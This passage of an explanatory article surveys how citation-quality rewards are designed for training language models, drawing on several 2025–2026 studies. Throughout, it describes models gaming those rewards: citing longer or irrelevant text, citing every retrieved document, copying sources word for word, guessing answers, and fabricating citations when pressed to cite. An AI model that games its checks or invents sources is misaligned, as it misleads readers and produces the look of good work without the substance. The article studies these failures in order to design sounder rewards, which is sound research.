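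A model in training will learn any shortcut its reward allows. It could raise its overlap by pasting in more of the report, relevant or not, or lower it by writing "No lorry may use this bridge", which is false but gets a perfect score of 1.

The four tests have gaps too. A model could credit the report but leave the quotation marks off the copied sentence, so the exactness test would have nothing to check. Software could catch this by searching for long unmarked runs of the source's words. A model could also avoid the need for citations by making no claims, so the tests have to accompany a reward for answering the question correctly. A claim supported by an unreliable source also passes. An answer that cites an invented report scores 0, the same as one that cites nothing, although it misleads the reader more. A negative score for invented sources would be fairer.

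### Rewarding citations that hold up

Since 2025, several teams have trained models with rewards that resemble parts of the third design. Checking support is the hardest part to automate. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, do it without human labels by taking text away from the model and seeing what happens. If a citation is good, the model should still be likely to write its statement when it sees only the cited sentences, and unlikely to write it when those sentences are missing. The reward is

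$$R=\log P(r\mid E)-\log P(r\mid C\setminus E)$$

where $r$ is the statement, $E$ is the set of cited sentences and $C\setminus E$ is the rest of the document. Suppose the model gives the statement about 18 tonnes a probability of 0.4 when it sees only the cited sentence and 0.01 when it sees everything else. The reward is then log 40, or about 3.7. An irrelevant citation would swap the two probabilities and earn −3.7.

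For each statement, the model proposes ten sets of citations, and software keeps the set with the highest reward. The selected citations become the preferred texts for a variant of DPO. On a benchmark of questions about long documents, training raised the citation score, which combines precision and coverage, from 73.8 to 77.9. Picking the best of ten again after training raised it to 79.1. Answer accuracy hardly changed.

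In the first attempt at this training, the model learned to cite more text instead of better text, because the best citations tended to be slightly longer than the rejected ones. On one set of questions, precision fell from 77.9% before training to 62.9%. Chuang and colleagues fixed this by adding random nearby sentences to the rejected citations until the lengths matched, and precision rose to 82.3%. Quote-Tuning needed a similar rule about the length of answers.

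SelfCite's reward measures which sentences the model relied on, not whether it interpreted them correctly. If the model misread a sentence in the report and wrote "80 tonnes", citing that sentence could still earn the highest reward.

Other teams use a second language model to judge support. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trains research agents with a citation reward that covers credit, support and part of need. The judge gives a cited claim 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none, and separately checks whether the cited text is relevant. Each claim's score is the harmonic mean of its support and relevance scores, so partial support from a relevant source scores 0.67. A factual claim without a citation scores 0, and a linking sentence that needs no source scores 1.

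In the bridge example, this reward would score both credited answers 1 and both uncredited answers 0. But it doesn't test whether quotations are exact. If the model changed "carry" to "bear" inside the quotation marks, a judge would still find full support. Ordinary software can check the wording, so there is little reason to leave that test out.

*DEEPRUBRIC* adapted its reward from *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025), which trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write long research reports. During training, a language model compares several of the trained model's reports and writes new marking criteria, including negative ones for tricks it finds, such as copying retrieved text word for word to raise citation precision. Reinforcement learning raised the trained model's score on a benchmark of scientific questions from 72.3 to 88.3. That score also covers relevance and content,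 so better citations account for only part of the gain.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) rewards a search agent when its citations cover every step needed to reach the answer, and subtracts points for irrelevant ones. Without the penalty, an agent could game the reward by citing every document it had found.

Rewarding only the final answer can make citation worse. *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) broke difficult questions into about ten facts that an agent should establish on the way to the answer. Before reinforcement learning, the pages cited by the larger model supported 6.2 of these facts on average. Training that rewarded only correct answers lowered this to 5.3, apparently because the agent learned to guess from a few clues. A reward that also counted supported facts raised it to 6.6. On one hard search benchmark, the agent trained with this reward reached 24.8%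 accuracy, compared with 18.9% for the agent rewarded only for correct answers.

In that project, the researchers credited a supported fact only if a chain of other supported facts linked it to the answer. When they removed this rule for their smaller model, the model collected true but unrelated facts, and its accuracy fell from 17.5% to 15.1%. They also gave the citation bonus only for correct answers. Giving it for wrong answers as well lowered accuracy to 13.3%.

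A system can also rule out invented papers by design. In *ATTRICITE* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model reads a passage with its citation missing, searches a database of papers and must choose one that the search returned. It earns 1 for choosing the paper that the passage's author cited and 0 otherwise. This reward is easy to compute and hard to dispute, but it gives no credit for a different paper that would support the claim just as well or better.

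### Rewarding citations without checking them

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi tested what models do when they are pressed to cite and nobody checks. Naboulsi gave twelve open models, some raw and others at later stages of training, 900 questions on law, science and medicine, a third of which had no correct citation. When the prompt asked for at least two citations, the estimated share of the trained models' answers containing a fabricated citation rose from 34% to 74%. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning sources raised it only to 45%.

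Naboulsi also built a simple preference model that judged only surface features of citations, such as their number and whether the names seemed plausible. It preferred the fully trained model's answer to the raw model's in 86% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, this fell to 52%, about the same as chance, so the preference model was rewarding the number of citations.

This shows how an unchecked reward for credit could encourage fabrication, but not that such a reward caused it in these models. Most of the rise had already appeared by the end of the first stage of training, in which a model imitates example answers, before any preference training. The models may simply have learned to do what the prompt asked. Naboulsi concludes that settling the cause would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.
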